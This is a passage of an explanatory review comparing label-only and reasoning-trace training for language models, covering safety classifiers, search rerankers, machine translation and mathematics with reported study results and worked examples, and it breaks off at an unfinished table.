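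A developer without access to the logits can ask the model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. For QwQ-32B on the safety task, the two kinds of score gave these values for recall at 1%:

| Source of the score | Direct | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the label | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Stated confidence | 10.0% | 15.5% |

Reasoning helps when the score is the model's stated confidence. But the stated values are coarse, and if more than 1% of the safe texts share the highest value, no threshold can keep false positives within 1%, so recall is zero. This happened on five of the nine test sets with direct answers and on four with reasoning. The prompt also affects recall. Both rows used a prompt that asked for a confidence figure, and with that prompt the reasoning mode's label probabilities gave a recall of 16.8%, about twice the 8.1% from the main experiment.

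Chegini and colleagues also checked whether the spelling of the labels mattered. With "SAFE" and "UNSAFE", or the same words in lower case, Qwen2.5-32B still had higher recall without reasoning on all three test sets they tried.

### Training on labels from the same data

Chegini and colleagues tested prompted models and models trained on traces, both with and without reasoning, but they did not test models trained only on labels. Two studies of the same safety data partly cover those missing tests, and their results conflict. Liu and colleagues trained some Llama models on labels from the four source datasets and others on the traces built from them. With 1 billion parameters, the average F1 was 74.7 for models trained on labels and 81.0 for models trained on traces. With 8 billion, it was 67.5 and 83.3.

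Na trained the same 1-billion-parameter Llama on labels alone and on traces, three times each, with the same examples and schedule, and got 81.4 for both. This comparison is more convincing than that of Liu and colleagues, because something seems to have gone wrong with their label-only models. Their 8-billion-parameter model had an F1 of 87.7 at detecting refusals when they trained it on one of the four datasets, but 56.6 when they added the other three. A lack of reasoning can't explain that drop, since both versions were trained only on labels.

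At a 1% false positive rate, Na found a recall of 44.8% for a label-only model and 10.1% for a model that reasons. Chegini and colleagues found similar figures, 40.0% and 13.8%, but Na's label-only model was ModernBERT, a 395-million-parameter network that reads the whole text at once and outputs only class scores. Na's two models therefore differ in architecture as well as reasoning. Na doesn't report recall at this false positive rate for the label-only Llama, which would have separated the two effects, and neither study included a label-only model with reasoning.

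Na also argues that the model's verdict is set before the reasoning begins. Sampling the reasoning again and taking a majority vote changed only 5% of the verdicts, and a simple classifier applied to the model's internal state gave about the same confidence in "harmful" early and late in the trace. But stable verdicts across traces don't show that the model would have reached the same verdicts without reasoning. In the 8-billion-parameter model that Chegini and colleagues trained on this data, accuracy on OpenAI's moderation set differed by 14.9 points with and without reasoning, so reasoning must have changed at least 14.9% of the verdicts.

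## Ranking search results

A search engine usually works in two steps. A fast first stage picks perhaps 100 candidate passages out of millions, often by matching words, and a slower model called a reranker then puts them in order. Reasoning could harm a reranker in much the same way as a safety filter with a strict limit on false alarms, because both depend on the order of their highest scores. Jedidi, Chuang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Don't "Overthink" Passage Reranking* by training the same models on the same examples with and without reasoning traces. They also ran the trace-trained models with reasoning disabled.

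### From a yes/no answer to a ranking

A pointwise reranker reads the query with one passage at a time and answers "true" (relevant) or "false". The passage's relevance score is the probability of "true", calculated with a softmax over the logits of the two answers, as P(yes) was for the toxic comment. The reranker scores every candidate and sorts them by score.

The usual measure of the resulting order is NDCG@10. Each of the first ten passages contributes its relevance grade g, divided by a discount that grows with its position i:

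DCG = Σ gᵢ / log₂(i + 1).

NDCG is this sum divided by the sum for the best possible order, so a perfect ranking scores 1. Studies often multiply it by 100.

Suppose a search for "how to help a jammed finger" returns three passages. Passage A explains the treatment in full (grade 3), B mentions a splint in passing (grade 1), and C is a recipe for finger food (grade 0). The best order, A, B, C, has a DCG of 3/1 + 1/1.585 + 0 = 3.63. Swapping A and B lowers the DCG to 1/1 + 3/1.585 + 0 = 2.89, so NDCG falls from 1 to 2.89/3.63 = 0.80.

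For a yes/no test, suppose that only grades of 2 and above count as relevant. Two invented rerankers then compare as follows:

| Reranker | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C | Correct verdicts | NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says "true" to everything | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 1 of 3 | 1.00 |
| Gives extreme scores | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 2 of 3 | 0.80 |

The second is the better classifier and the worse ranker.

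### The same data with and without traces

Jedidi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on about 386,000 pairs of queries and passages from MS MARCO, a collection of web searches. DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, had written a reasoning trace and a verdict for each pair. They trained one version of each model on the verdicts alone and another on both the traces and the verdicts. They disabled the second version's reasoning with the NoThinking method.

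They tested the models on 308 MS MARCO queries and on BRIGHT, a benchmark of 1,384 queries from 12 datasets. BRIGHT includes questions from online forums, coding problems and theorems. Finding the right passage for these queries often takes more than matching words or topics. The table shows average NDCG@10, multiplied by 100. The reasoning gain is for the models trained on traces.

| Size | Test | Labels, direct | Traces, direct | Traces, reasoning | Reasoning gain |
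|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | MS MARCO | 61.3 | 56.7 | 55.9 | −0.8 |
| 3B | MS MARCO | 61.5 | 58.3 | 57.8 | −0.5 |
| 7B | MS MARCO | 62.4 | 58.8 | 57.4 | −1.4 |
| 1.5B | BRIGHT | 19.0 | 11.6 | 15.6 | +4.0 |
| 3B | BRIGHT | 24.6 | 23.4 | 23.6 | +0.2 |
| 7B | BRIGHT | 31.0 | 30.8 | 27.8 | −3.0 |

From the smallest model size to the largest, the label-only models beat the models that reasoned by 5.3, 3.7 and 5 points on MS MARCO and by 3.4, 1 and 3.2 points on BRIGHT. Disabling the 7B model's reasoning raised its scores on the two benchmarks by 1.4 and 3 points, although it had never trained on direct answers, a format mismatch that should have lowered them.

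The 1.5B model scored 4 points lower on BRIGHT without its reasoning, so reasoning can help a small model on hard queries. But the first-stage order scored 27.0 before reranking, and every 1.5B and 3B model lowered that score. The first stage had an advantage, because it searched with queries that GPT-4 had expanded, while the rerankers saw only the original queries.

The 3B label-only model's 1-point lead is also fragile, because it comes entirely from one dataset, on the programming language Pony. The label-only model scored 42.0 on that dataset and the reasoning model scored 26.2. On the other 11 datasets, the reasoning model was ahead by an average of 0.3 points. The 7B label-only model's lead is more solid, as it was ahead on every dataset except one on competition mathematics.

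### A better classifier that ranks worse

Jedidi and colleagues also scored the 7B models as yes/no classifiers on the MS MARCO tests, with a threshold of 0.5. Reasoning raised the average F1 of the model trained on traces from 58.4 to 60.1, although it made that model's rankings worse. The label-only model was the best at both tasks, with an average F1 of 63.2.

Their explanation is partial relevance. On the 2019 MS MARCO test, they counted how many scores fell between 0.1 and 0.9:

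| 7B model | Scores between 0.1 and 0.9 | NDCG@10, all MS MARCO tests |
|---|---|---|
| Labels, direct | 11.4% | 62.4 |
| Traces, reasoning | almost none | 57.4 |
| Traces, reasoning disabled | 21.4% | 58.8 |
| Traces, average of eight reasoning runs | 20% | 59.2 |

One example is a real passage for the jammed finger query, which compares jammed and broken fingers and mentions that a splint may help both. In its reasoning trace, the model called the passage "somewhat relevant" but not comprehensive. It then had to choose between two answers, and it chose "true" with a score of 0.999. With reasoning disabled, the score was 0.810, and the label-only model gave the passage 0.374.

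With reasoning, 29.0% of the scores were above 0.9, or about 29 of the 100 candidates for a typical query. NDCG@10 counts only the top ten, so tiny differences between near-certain scores decide which passages a user sees first. This harms a ranking more than a yes/no decision, where 0.91 and 0.999 give the same answer.

The share of intermediate scores is only a rough guide to quality, though. With its reasoning disabled, the model produced almost twice as many intermediate scores as the label-only model but ranked the passages worse. As with the safety filters, extreme scores do no harm by themselves if they keep the passages in the right order.

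The threshold probably explains part of the paradox too. With its reasoning disabled, the model accepted passages too readily. Its average recall rose from 77.8% to 83.0%, while its precision (the share of accepted passages that were relevant) fell from 49.3% to 45.5%. A higher threshold might have recovered some of the lost F1 without changing the ranking.

Whether reasoning helps also depends on what share of the passages are relevant. In *Rethinking Reasoning in Document Ranking*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained reasoning and label-only Qwen3 models on the same 386,000 examples, then tested them as classifiers on pools in which a third of the passages were relevant. On MS MARCO, the 8B reasoning model accepted 35.9% of the relevant passages and 14.5% of the others, while the label-only model accepted 25.5% and 5.8%. With relevant and irrelevant passages weighted equally, the reasoning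 model was slightly more accurate. But at these rates, if only 10 of 100 candidates were relevant, it would accept about 4 relevant passages and 13 irrelevant ones, compared with 3 and 5 for the label-only model.

Averaging a passage's scores over several reasoning traces restores some of their gradation. With eight traces per passage, the 7B reasoning model of Jedidi and colleagues improved from 57.4 to 59.2 on MS MARCO and from 27.8 to 30.7 on BRIGHT. Three traces worked almost as well. The label-only model, which needs no traces, still scored 3.2 points higher on MS MARCO and 0.3 points higher on BRIGHT.

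### Whose reasoning the labels contain

The label-only models learned from labels that DeepSeek-R1 produced after reasoning, so R1's reasoning may account for some of their quality. The experiment supports leaving reasoning out at test time, but it doesn't show that reasoning is useless for producing training labels.

Poor imitation of R1 doesn't seem to explain the result. Three annotators checked 50 pairs for Lu and colleagues and judged 86% of the 8B model's traces correct, compared with 88% of R1's.

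Jedidi and colleagues tested a single model family, with no model above 7 billion parameters. They used only supervised training and trained each model once. They also didn't test the label-only models with reasoning, so that cell of the grid is empty, as are the rows for prompting and reward.

### Larger models, rewards and graded labels

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) filled several of these gaps in *Beyond Polarization*. They compared training on labels alone with training on reasoning traces from either DeepSeek-R1 or Gemini 3 Pro. They used seven Qwen models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and tested each on BRIGHT and two MS MARCO sets. The label-only model scored higher in 41 of the 42 comparisons. The exception was Qwen2.5-14B on BRIGHT, where the model trained on R1's traces scored 22.6 and the label-only model scored 22.1. Label-only training also produced higher scores on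 all three tests for Llama 3.1 8B.

Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B scored 55.5 on the 2019 MS MARCO test with direct answers and 55.6 with reasoning. Fine-tuning improved direct answers more. Training on labels raised the direct score to 71.2, while training on R1's traces raised the score with reasoning to 66.4. Qwen3-32B, however, already scored 9.2 points lower with reasoning on this test before fine-tuning.

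Chen and colleagues then used GRPO to train three of the reasoning models further, mainly rewarding correct verdicts. These models classified passages at least as accurately as the label-only ones in eight of nine comparisons, but ranked passages worse in all nine, by 0.3 to 3.7 points. The average ranking gap fell from 6.2 points to 2.0. Some of the remaining gaps are too small to be reliable. The gap for the 14B model on the 2019 test was 0.3 points, while the label-only version's scores on that test had a standard deviation of 1.74 across three random seeds.

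A reward for correct verdicts doesn't directly teach a model which of two relevant passages should come first. Other rerankers use rewards that do. *ERank* (2025) scores passages one at a time but bases the reward on the order of the whole list. *GroupRank* (2025) adds a penalty when the distribution of the model's scores differs from the reference distribution, to discourage extreme scores.

Graded labels, which Jedidi and colleagues had proposed as a remedy, also helped. Chen and colleagues trained models to give both a verdict and a score from 0 to 4, then ranked passages by combining the two. The best scores still came from direct answers, but on the two MS MARCO sets the gap between direct and reasoning models averaged 4.9 points with graded labels and 8.4 without. These averages suggest that the relative gap narrowed, although Chen and colleagues write that it did not.

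They suspect a deeper limit, that written text can't carry the fine differences in relevance that the model represents internally. To test this, they trained Qwen3-8B to give its label both before and after the trace. Ranking by the first label gave 72.7 on the 2019 test, and ranking by the second gave 68.2, although the two labels were always the same. But the model could have learned to copy the first label, since it comes earlier in the same text. Copying would push the second score towards 0 or 1 whatever the trace contained. The model can also still read the query and passage when it gives its final label, so it doesn't have to rely on the written text alone.

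### Ranking a whole list

A listwise reranker reads several passages together and writes their order, for example "[3] > [1] > [2]". It doesn't score each passage separately, so score polarisation can't harm it in the same way, and it can compare passages directly in its reasoning. Because 100 passages often don't fit into the input, it typically ranks 20 at a time, starting at the bottom of the list and moving up in steps of 10.

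The clearest controlled gain from reasoning comes from Liu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonRank*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 13,000 lists, with and without traces from DeepSeek-R1, and then by reward. These are its scores on BRIGHT:

| Training | Direct | Reasoning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 32.96 | 33.15 | +0.19 |
| SFT, then reward | 33.60 | 35.74 | +2.14 |

Most of the advantage appeared only after training with a reward. For the reasoning model, the reward combined NDCG@10 with two other measures, because a good order within one window isn't always best for the final list. If a window contains two relevant passages, ranking them 1st and 11th gives an NDCG@10 of 0.61, while ranking them 9th and 10th gives only 0.36. But only the second order carries both passages into the next window.

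Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on the same lists with the same kind of reward and got the opposite result. After training by reward, answering directly scored higher on BRIGHT than reasoning did, by 0.9 points for the 4B model and 1.2 for the 8B model. Reasoning had done better on a sample of the training lists, by 0.6 points for the 8B model, so it seems to have helped the model fit the training data without helping it on new queries. The two studies also used different base models and first-stage search, and either difference could explain the opposite results.

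A newer reranker trained with rewards has a larger reported gain. In *Think Thrice Before Reranking*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to analyse how well passages match the topic, whether they satisfy the searcher's intent and what evidence they contain. The model ranks the passages after each of these three analyses and then combines the results. The 7B version scored 37.13 on BRIGHT, compared with 34.78 without the reward stage and 32.18 without any reasoning.

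That 4.95-point gain from reasoning may be overstated. The direct model in *ReasonRank* scored 33.60 on the same benchmark with the same first-stage search, so a stronger direct baseline was possible. Compared with that model, the gain would be about 3.5 points, though the training data differ. Liu, Chen and colleagues don't explain how they trained their version without reasoning, which makes the comparison harder to judge.

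A model can also do well on such queries without writing out reasoning. *Query-focused and Memory-aware Reranker for Long Context Processing* (2026) describes one such model, which has 3 billion parameters and was trained only on the relevance labels from the *ReasonRank* data. Its average score on BRIGHT was higher than that of the 32-billion-parameter ReasonRank model.

### Shorter traces

If reasoning does help a listwise reranker, it may not need to be long. *Stop Overthinking* (Liu and Li, 2026) studied Rank-K, a 32-billion-parameter model that often writes thousands of tokens before it ranks a list. On the 2020 MS MARCO test, increasing the average response from 835 to 5,131 tokens left NDCG@10 at around 0.642.

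To shorten the traces, Liu and Li sampled 16 responses to each of 50,000 training queries. They kept responses that ranked at least as well as the average for that query and were shorter than average, and chose the shortest of these. This left about 11,000 examples, on which they fine-tuned the same model. With two different first-stage search methods, the results averaged over five test sets were:

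| First stage | Tokens before | Tokens after | NDCG@10 before | NDCG@10 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (word matching) | 2,100 | 1,322 | 0.525 | 0.523 |
| SPLADE-v3 (learned) | 2,426 | 1,607 | 0.642 | 0.640 |

The original model often proposed an order, expressed doubt about it, went over the same sentences again and returned to the first order. On average, 21% of the rankings in a trace came after the last new one, so they repeated earlier ones. Fine-tuning cut this share to 12.6%. Training by reward can have a similar effect without any rule about length. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, it cut the average trace from 398 to 172 tokens and raised the reasoning model's scores.

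Liu and Li also argue that reasoning makes a reranker more robust. On translated news articles, Rank-K improved the first-stage ranking, while RankZephyr, which answers directly, made it worse. But RankZephyr has only 7 billion parameters and was trained on different data. Without a version of Rank-K trained on the same lists to answer directly, the experiment shows that the model can work with less reasoning but doesn't show that it needs to reason at all.

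### Reasoning once per query

A pointwise reranker that reasons must write a trace for every candidate, while reasoning about the query alone takes only one trace and can help a great deal. In Lu and colleagues' comparison on BRIGHT, word matching scored 14.5 with the original queries and 26.5 with queries that GPT-4 had expanded by reasoning about them. Their label-only 4B reranker then raised the 26.5 to about 33 without writing any reasoning. *QReason* (2026) applies the idea to reranking by giving rewritten queries to models that rank the passages directly.

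## Machine translation

A translation model outputs text instead of a label, so score polarisation can't harm it the way it harms safety filters and rerankers. Reasoning can only affect the words of the translation. *LLM Reasoning for Machine Translation* (Zebaze, Bawden and Sagot, 2025) tested whether fine-tuning a model to think before it translates improves its translations. The baseline was ordinary fine-tuning on sentences and their translations, the counterpart of label-only fine-tuning.

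The translations were scored with two metrics. BLEU measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 100. MetricX uses a neural network to estimate the errors in a translation, on a scale from 0 (none) to 25, so lower scores are better.

### Thinking without fine-tuning

Zebaze and colleagues first had six Qwen3 models translate from English into ten languages with and without thinking. On FLORES-200, a standard test set, the 32-billion-parameter model averaged 33.6 BLEU with thinking and 33.4 without. MetricX scores usually differed by less than half a point. They draw the same conclusion from a set of news texts, although thinking helped slightly there. It improved the MetricX scores of the models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters in 25 of 30 comparisons, by an average of 0.2 points.

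Other studies of prompted models disagree on whether reasoning helps. Rajaee, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Reasoning Capability on Machine Translation in Large Language Models*, found that reasoning lowered the average XCOMET-XL score of all four models they tested, by 0.3 points for Claude 4 Opus and up to 3.8 for DeepSeek-R1. XCOMET-XL is a neural metric on which higher is better. On other texts, *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026) reports that reasoning improved MetricX scores by 0.39 points for Qwen3-32B and 0.26 for Gemma4-31B.

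Rajaee and colleagues blame the form of the reasoning. The models mostly translated one segment after another and rarely tried an alternative or went back to make corrections. Making a model think for longer doesn't fix this. In *Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation*, Li, Ji and Tiedemann (2025) inserted the word "wait" when a model was about to stop thinking, and 55 of 64 scores fell. Thinking was more useful when the model already had a draft to correct. When Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters revised their own translations, they often failed to improve them without thinking, but consistently improved them with 500 or 1,000 tokens of thinking.

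### Explanations and translation steps

Zebaze and colleagues fine-tuned gemma-3-4b-pt, a 4-billion-parameter Google model without instruction training, to translate from English into Xhosa, a southern African language with relatively little text online. A larger teacher model, Meta's Llama-4-Scout, wrote the reasoning traces. The training data had the same source sentences and target translations with and without traces.

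In one set of experiments, the teacher saw both the sentence and its translation and explained, in the first person, how to get from one to the other. It followed one of six templates:

- start from the subject, verb and object, then refine the result;
- pass through a simplified intermediate form;
- translate the result back into English and compare it with the original;
- use the context of the conversation;
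- justify each choice of words;
- change the sentence structure to suit the target language.

In another set, the teacher itself translated the sentence using a multi-step prompting strategy, and the output of those steps became the trace. Zebaze and colleagues tried five such strategies. MAPS collects keywords, topics and a related example, and writes a draft from each. SBYS analyses difficult expressions, then drafts, refines and proofreads. TEaR drafts, lists the errors and corrects them. Self-Refine rewrites its draft several times. CompTra splits the sentence into short phrases and translates each one.

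The table shows approximate changes relative to ordinary fine-tuning, which scored about 14 BLEU and 8 MetricX. In the experiments in the last two rows, the student never wrote a trace.

| What the teacher's work became | BLEU | MetricX |
|---|---|---|
| Traces that explain the translation (six templates) | −0.5 | +0.5 (worse) |
| Traces of translation steps, MAPS | up to +3.5 | up to −2 (better) |
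| Traces of translation steps, other strategies | +2 | −1.5 (better) |
| Better target translations | +4 | −2.4 (better) |
| Additional sentence pairs from paraphrases | +4 | −2 (better) |

None of the six templates beat ordinary fine-tuning. Training on explanations from a reasoning model, a 70-billion-parameter Llama distilled from DeepSeek-R1, worked about as well as ordinary fine-tuning but no better. Zebaze and colleagues also tested a second language, Lithuanian, by training gemma-3-1b-pt on explanations from gemma-3-27b-it. The resulting models scored up to 5 BLEU and 4 MetricX points worse than those trained with ordinary fine-tuning.

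The trace-trained models also had an advantage in training, since each of their 5,000 updates used 64 examples, compared with 16 for ordinary fine-tuning. This makes the poor results from explanations more convincing. The larger batches could account for part of the gain from translation steps, but not all of it, because the models trained on explanations had them too and still did worse than ordinary fine-tuning.

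### Drafts that beat the reference

Zebaze and colleagues attribute the gains to the translations inside the traces. A MAPS trace contains four drafts of the sentence, and some may be better than the target the student is supposed to learn. The Xhosa targets could be improved on because they were also machine-written. They came from a method that the same researchers introduced in *TopXGen* (2025), in which a language model writes text in the low-resource language and a model then translates it into English.

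To test their explanation, they used an automatic quality estimator to choose the best translation from the original target and all the teacher's drafts, and made it the new target. Ordinary fine-tuning on these targets, with the same number of sentence pairs, raised BLEU from 14 to 18 and improved MetricX from 8 to 5.6. The student scored better than its teacher, which got 16.9 BLEU and 6.53 MetricX when it translated the test sentences without any special strategy.

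Three further results fit the explanation:

- Once the target was at least as good as every draft in the trace, adding the trace generally brought no further gain for MAPS, SBYS, TEaR and Self-Refine.
- When the teacher was gemma-3-4b-it, a model no larger than the student, traces of translation steps no longer beat ordinary fine-tuning.
- With gemma-3-27b-it as the teacher, SBYS traces did worse than ordinary fine-tuning, but the drafts taken out of them and used as targets did better. The useful drafts were there, and the rest of the trace seems to have drowned them out.

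CompTra doesn't fit, because its traces contain only translations of short phrases, which can't replace the target for a whole sentence. Yet they still beat ordinary fine-tuning. Zebaze and colleagues therefore tested whether the phrases help simply as additional data. They compared CompTra with three other ways of generating related pairs, and used the pairs either as a trace or as separate training examples:

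| Pairs made from | Better use of the pairs |
|---|---|
| Paraphrases of the sentence | Separate examples |
| New sentences with the same syntax | Separate examples |
| Difficult expressions in the sentence | Trace |
| Short phrases from the sentence (CompTra) | Trace |

Complete new sentences helped more as training data than in the trace, while short phrases, which largely repeat what the original pair already contains, helped more in the trace. The phrases must therefore help there in a way that they can't as extra data, perhaps by giving the model pieces of the translation just before it needs them. In Lithuanian, CompTra traces matched ordinary fine-tuning with added paraphrases, which used six times as many training pairs.

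Reinforcement learning didn't change the models' ranking. GRPO on a second dataset improved the ordinary model, the one trained on CompTra traces and the one trained on explanations by about 1.3 BLEU each. Continuing ordinary fine-tuning on the same dataset added about 6 BLEU and used one GPU instead of three.

### A second test of the explanation

Rajaee and colleagues dispute part of this study. They fine-tuned Command-A-Reasoning, a 111-billion-parameter model from Cohere, on 28,000 examples and tested it in nine languages. Ordinary fine-tuning gave an average XCOMET-XL score of 81.5. Generic reasoning traces gave 81.6, and traces with a draft followed by corrections for accuracy and fluency gave 82.0. They write that their results don't support the conclusion that traces fail to beat ordinary fine-tuning. But the two studies disagree less than this suggests, because generic traces raised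 the score by only 0.1 points, and Zebaze and colleagues had also found gains from traces with drafts.

Rajaee and colleagues also varied the targets, which gives a good test of the idea that drafts help when they are better than the target. All the drafts came from Command-A-Translate, the strongest translator of the three models:

| Model that wrote the targets | Generic traces | Draft-and-correct traces | Difference |
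|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.1 | 78.7 | +1.6 |
| Command-A-Reasoning | 78.1 | 79.1 | +1.0 |
| Command-A-Translate | 81.6 | 82.0 | +0.4 |

The drafts helped more when the targets were weaker, as Zebaze and colleagues would predict. Changing the targets also had a far larger effect than changing the traces. The last row is harder for Zebaze and colleagues to explain. Rajaee and colleagues had kept only examples in which the final translation was clearly better than the first draft, so the drafts were worse than the targets, yet the traces still helped. The advantage over ordinary fine-tuning is only half a point, but it appears in all nine languages.

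### Training material or a step at test time

A trace can be useful in two ways. It can teach the model something during training, or writing it can help the model with the sentence in front of it. Zebaze and colleagues didn't run their trace-trained models without the trace, so their scores combine the two effects. With that extra test, the difference from ordinary fine-tuning splits into two parts:

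total difference = (trace-trained, direct − ordinary, direct) + (trace-trained, reasoning − trace-trained, direct).

The first part is what learning to write traces does for direct answers. The second is the reasoning gain.

*Reasoning about In-Context Samples for Machine-Translation* (Bouthors, Crego and Yvon, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B to translate between English and five European languages with up to three similar past translations in the prompt. Before translating, the model wrote pairs of matching phrases, such as "raised funds" and "a levé des fonds", a draft translation, or both. A fifth of the training examples had an empty reasoning trace, so direct answers were a familiar format.

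In *The Price of Reasoning*, Jungo and An (2026) used reinforcement learning (GRPO) to train two Qwen3.5 models on Swiss legal texts, with thinking either on or off throughout. They rewarded overlap with the reference translation. Their main metric was COMET, a neural metric on which higher is better. In the table, the BLEU scores are averages over prompts with zero to three past translations, and "ordinary" means training without reasoning.

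| Training with reasoning | Metric | Ordinary, direct | Reasoning-trained, direct | Reasoning-trained, reasoning | Effect on direct answers | Reasoning gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase pairs | BLEU | 44.0 | 43.4 | 44.3 | −0.6 | +0.9 |
| Drafts | BLEU | 44.0 | 43.2 | 43.0 | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| Phrase pairs and drafts | BLEU | 44.0 | 43.4 | 44.2 | −0.6 | +0.8 |
| Reward, 4B model | COMET | 79.09 | 78.61 | 82.05 | −0.48 | +3.44 |
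| Reward, 9B model | COMET | 81.66 | 80.80 | 82.50 | −0.86 | +1.70 |

Training models to reason made their direct answers slightly worse in every row. Where reasoning helped, all of the benefit came from writing it out at test time. Some reasoning-trained models for mathematics, by contrast, answer best directly. The direct answers in translation may have worsened partly because only a fifth of the trace-trained models' examples asked for a direct translation.

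The drafts failed because they offered nothing better than the targets, which fits the Xhosa results. The teacher's drafts scored about 38 BLEU, well below the ordinary model's 44, and the student's own drafts scored only about 30. When Bouthors and colleagues gave the student the teacher's drafts at test time, its translations improved by up to 2.2 BLEU. Drafts did raise BLEU in most settings on software texts from outside the training domains.

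Phrase pairs, by contrast, are useful as an intermediate step. They helped most when the past translations in the prompt shared few words with the reference, so the model had to pick out the relevant parts. When the prompt contained a close match, the ordinary model already translated well.

If traces help by providing better translations of the training sentences, a developer can use those translations as training targets without adding any computation when the model is in use. But if a trace helps the model work through the sentence it is translating, the model has to write one every time.

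### The price of the extra step

Jungo and An also switched thinking on when testing the models they had trained without it. COMET scores rose by 1.96 points for the 4B model and 0.66 for the 9B model. In the Netflix study, by contrast, reasoning lowered the scores of every model trained only on labels. Jungo and An's training was light, with most of the improvement coming from the first 1,000 to 1,500 sentence pairs, and the training left the models' existing ability to reason intact.

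However, these models reasoned at great length, and training with thinking on mainly shortened their reasoning. On about 18,100 test sentences, the 4B model produced 19.9 million tokens, compared with 8.1 million after training with thinking on. For the 9B model, the longer reasoning cost $1.03 instead of $0.28, and the scores were almost the same (82.32 with the longer reasoning and 82.50 with the shorter).

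Li and colleagues tested models fine-tuned on reasoning traces for literary translation. Quality on the training domain rose as the thinking budget increased from 100 to about 500 tokens, beyond which the models stopped using the extra budget. Some of that rise may only show that cutting the reasoning short had hurt quality at the smaller budgets, because the models had never trained on traces that broke off after 100 tokens. On document-length literary texts from outside the training data, the models kept thinking for longer but didn't translate any better.

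A larger model that doesn't reason can cost less than a smaller one that does, with a similar score. In Jungo and An's tests, the 9B model without reasoning scored 81.66 for $0.09, while the 4B model that reasoned in both training and use scored 82.05 for $0.24.

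## Mathematics and general questions

Mathematics provides the strongest evidence that fine-tuned models gain from reasoning. Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025), in *Scale or Reason?*, trained pairs of models on the same questions, one on ordinary answers and the other on reasoning traces. On open-ended mathematics, the largest model scored 53.6% after training on ordinary answers and 74.7% after training on traces. The study first appeared in September 2025 under the title *When Does Reasoning Matter?*

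### One teacher and matched students

Boizard and colleagues had a single teacher model, the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3, answer every training question twice, once with thinking off and once with thinking on. They used the two sets of answers to train Qwen2.5 student models of five sizes. The main training set had 1.3 million general questions.

They tested the students on four groups of tasks. The general multiple-choice tasks cover common sense and facts, and the general open-ended tasks involve answering from a passage or following instructions. The two mathematics groups range from school problems to competition problems. The table shows the score of the student trained on traces minus that of the student trained on ordinary answers, in percentage points.

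| Task group | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, open-ended | +16.4 | +23.5 | +12.5 | +14.0 | +8.1 |
| General, multiple choice | −6.1 | −0.2 | +3.6 | +5.2 | +8.1 |
| Mathematics, open-ended | +4.7 | +19.6 | +15.5 | +21.3 | +21.1 |
| Mathematics, multiple choice | +1.3 | +14.8 | +10.6 | +21.8 | +14.7 |

Training on reasoning traces greatly improved performance on mathematics and open-ended questions. On general multiple-choice questions, it lowered the smallest student's performance and made no difference to the next smallest. Each student answered in the style it had learned, so these results compare separately trained models and don't isolate the effect of reasoning at test time.

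Boizard and colleagues conclude that the format of the answer predicts the value of reasoning better than the subject does. Results from their second training set, 300,000 mathematics problems, cast some doubt on this. At every size, ordinary students trained only on mathematics did better on general open-ended questions than those trained on general data. With 7 billion parameters, the students trained on mathematics scored 66.5%, and those trained on general data scored 56.4%. The ordinary baseline in the first table was therefore weak on these questions.

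A developer could choose whichever training set works better for each kind of student. The comparison then looks like this, with scores in per cent:

| Task group | 7B, ordinary | 7B, traces | Difference | 14B, ordinary | 14B, traces | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, open-ended | 66.5 | 70.4 | +3.9 | 70.8 | 74.2 | +3.4 |
| General, multiple choice | 79.1 | 84.2 | +5.1 | 82.3 | 90.4 | +8.1 |
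| Mathematics, open-ended | 59.6 | 73.6 | +14.0 | 66.3 | 81.3 | +15.0 |
| Mathematics, multiple choice | 78.9 | 87.3 | +8.4 | 83.8 | 91.4 | +7.6 |

The advantage remains large on open-ended mathematics, but on general questions it is now smaller for open-ended ones than for multiple choice. For students of this size, the subject seems to matter at least as much as the format.

Written steps probably help more than even the mathematics figures show, because the ordinary answers already contain some steps. In one published training example, the ordinary answer works through a limit in 1,417 characters, while the version with a reasoning trace takes 11,225. The study therefore compares short working with long working, and neither student model has to answer a mathematics problem without written steps.

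Training on reasoning traces can also lower performance. On general open-ended questions, the smallest student scored 31.8% after training on ordinary mathematics answers and 8.2% after training on mathematics traces. The loss shrank steadily as student size increased, to 1.6 points for the largest student.

### What the extra tokens cost

Reasoning traces made outputs 5 to 20 times as long. Boizard and colleagues found that a developer with a fixed computing budget was usually better off using a larger model that answers without traces. On general multiple-choice questions, a 7B student trained without traces scored slightly higher than a 3B student trained with them, and training it took a fifth of the computation.

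Reasoning helps more on open-ended mathematics. The 3B student trained on reasoning traces scored 55.4%, higher than the 14B student trained without them, which is useful to people whose hardware can't hold the larger model. For models of 7 billion parameters and above, reasoning on open-ended tasks was about as good a use of test-time compute as a larger model. The paper is inconsistent about training compute. It states in one place that ordinary training was the more efficient choice at every scale, and in another that reasoning matched it from 7 billion parameters.

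Small students waste many of the extra tokens. Traces for wrong answers were about twice as long as traces for right answers in the smallest student, and 1.5 times as long in the largest. Cutting off long traces didn't help, because it lowered accuracy as well as compute. Training on ordinary answers for the first 75% of the examples and on traces for the rest used less compute and brought most of the gain.

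### Why written steps help with a sum

Suppose a shop buys 14 boxes of 12 pens, throws away 29 faulty pens and sells the rest for $3 each. It takes in (14 × 12 − 29) × 3 = $417.

A language model has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited amount of computation before each token. If it has to answer directly and writes numbers digit by digit, it must produce the first digit of the answer, 4, before the others. That digit depends on all three operations. For example, with 39 faulty pens instead of 29, the takings would be $387. The model therefore has to multiply, subtract and multiply again in one pass, holding the intermediate results in its activations.

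If it writes out its working, it can do one operation at a time:

| Text the model has just written | What it has to work out next |
|---|---|
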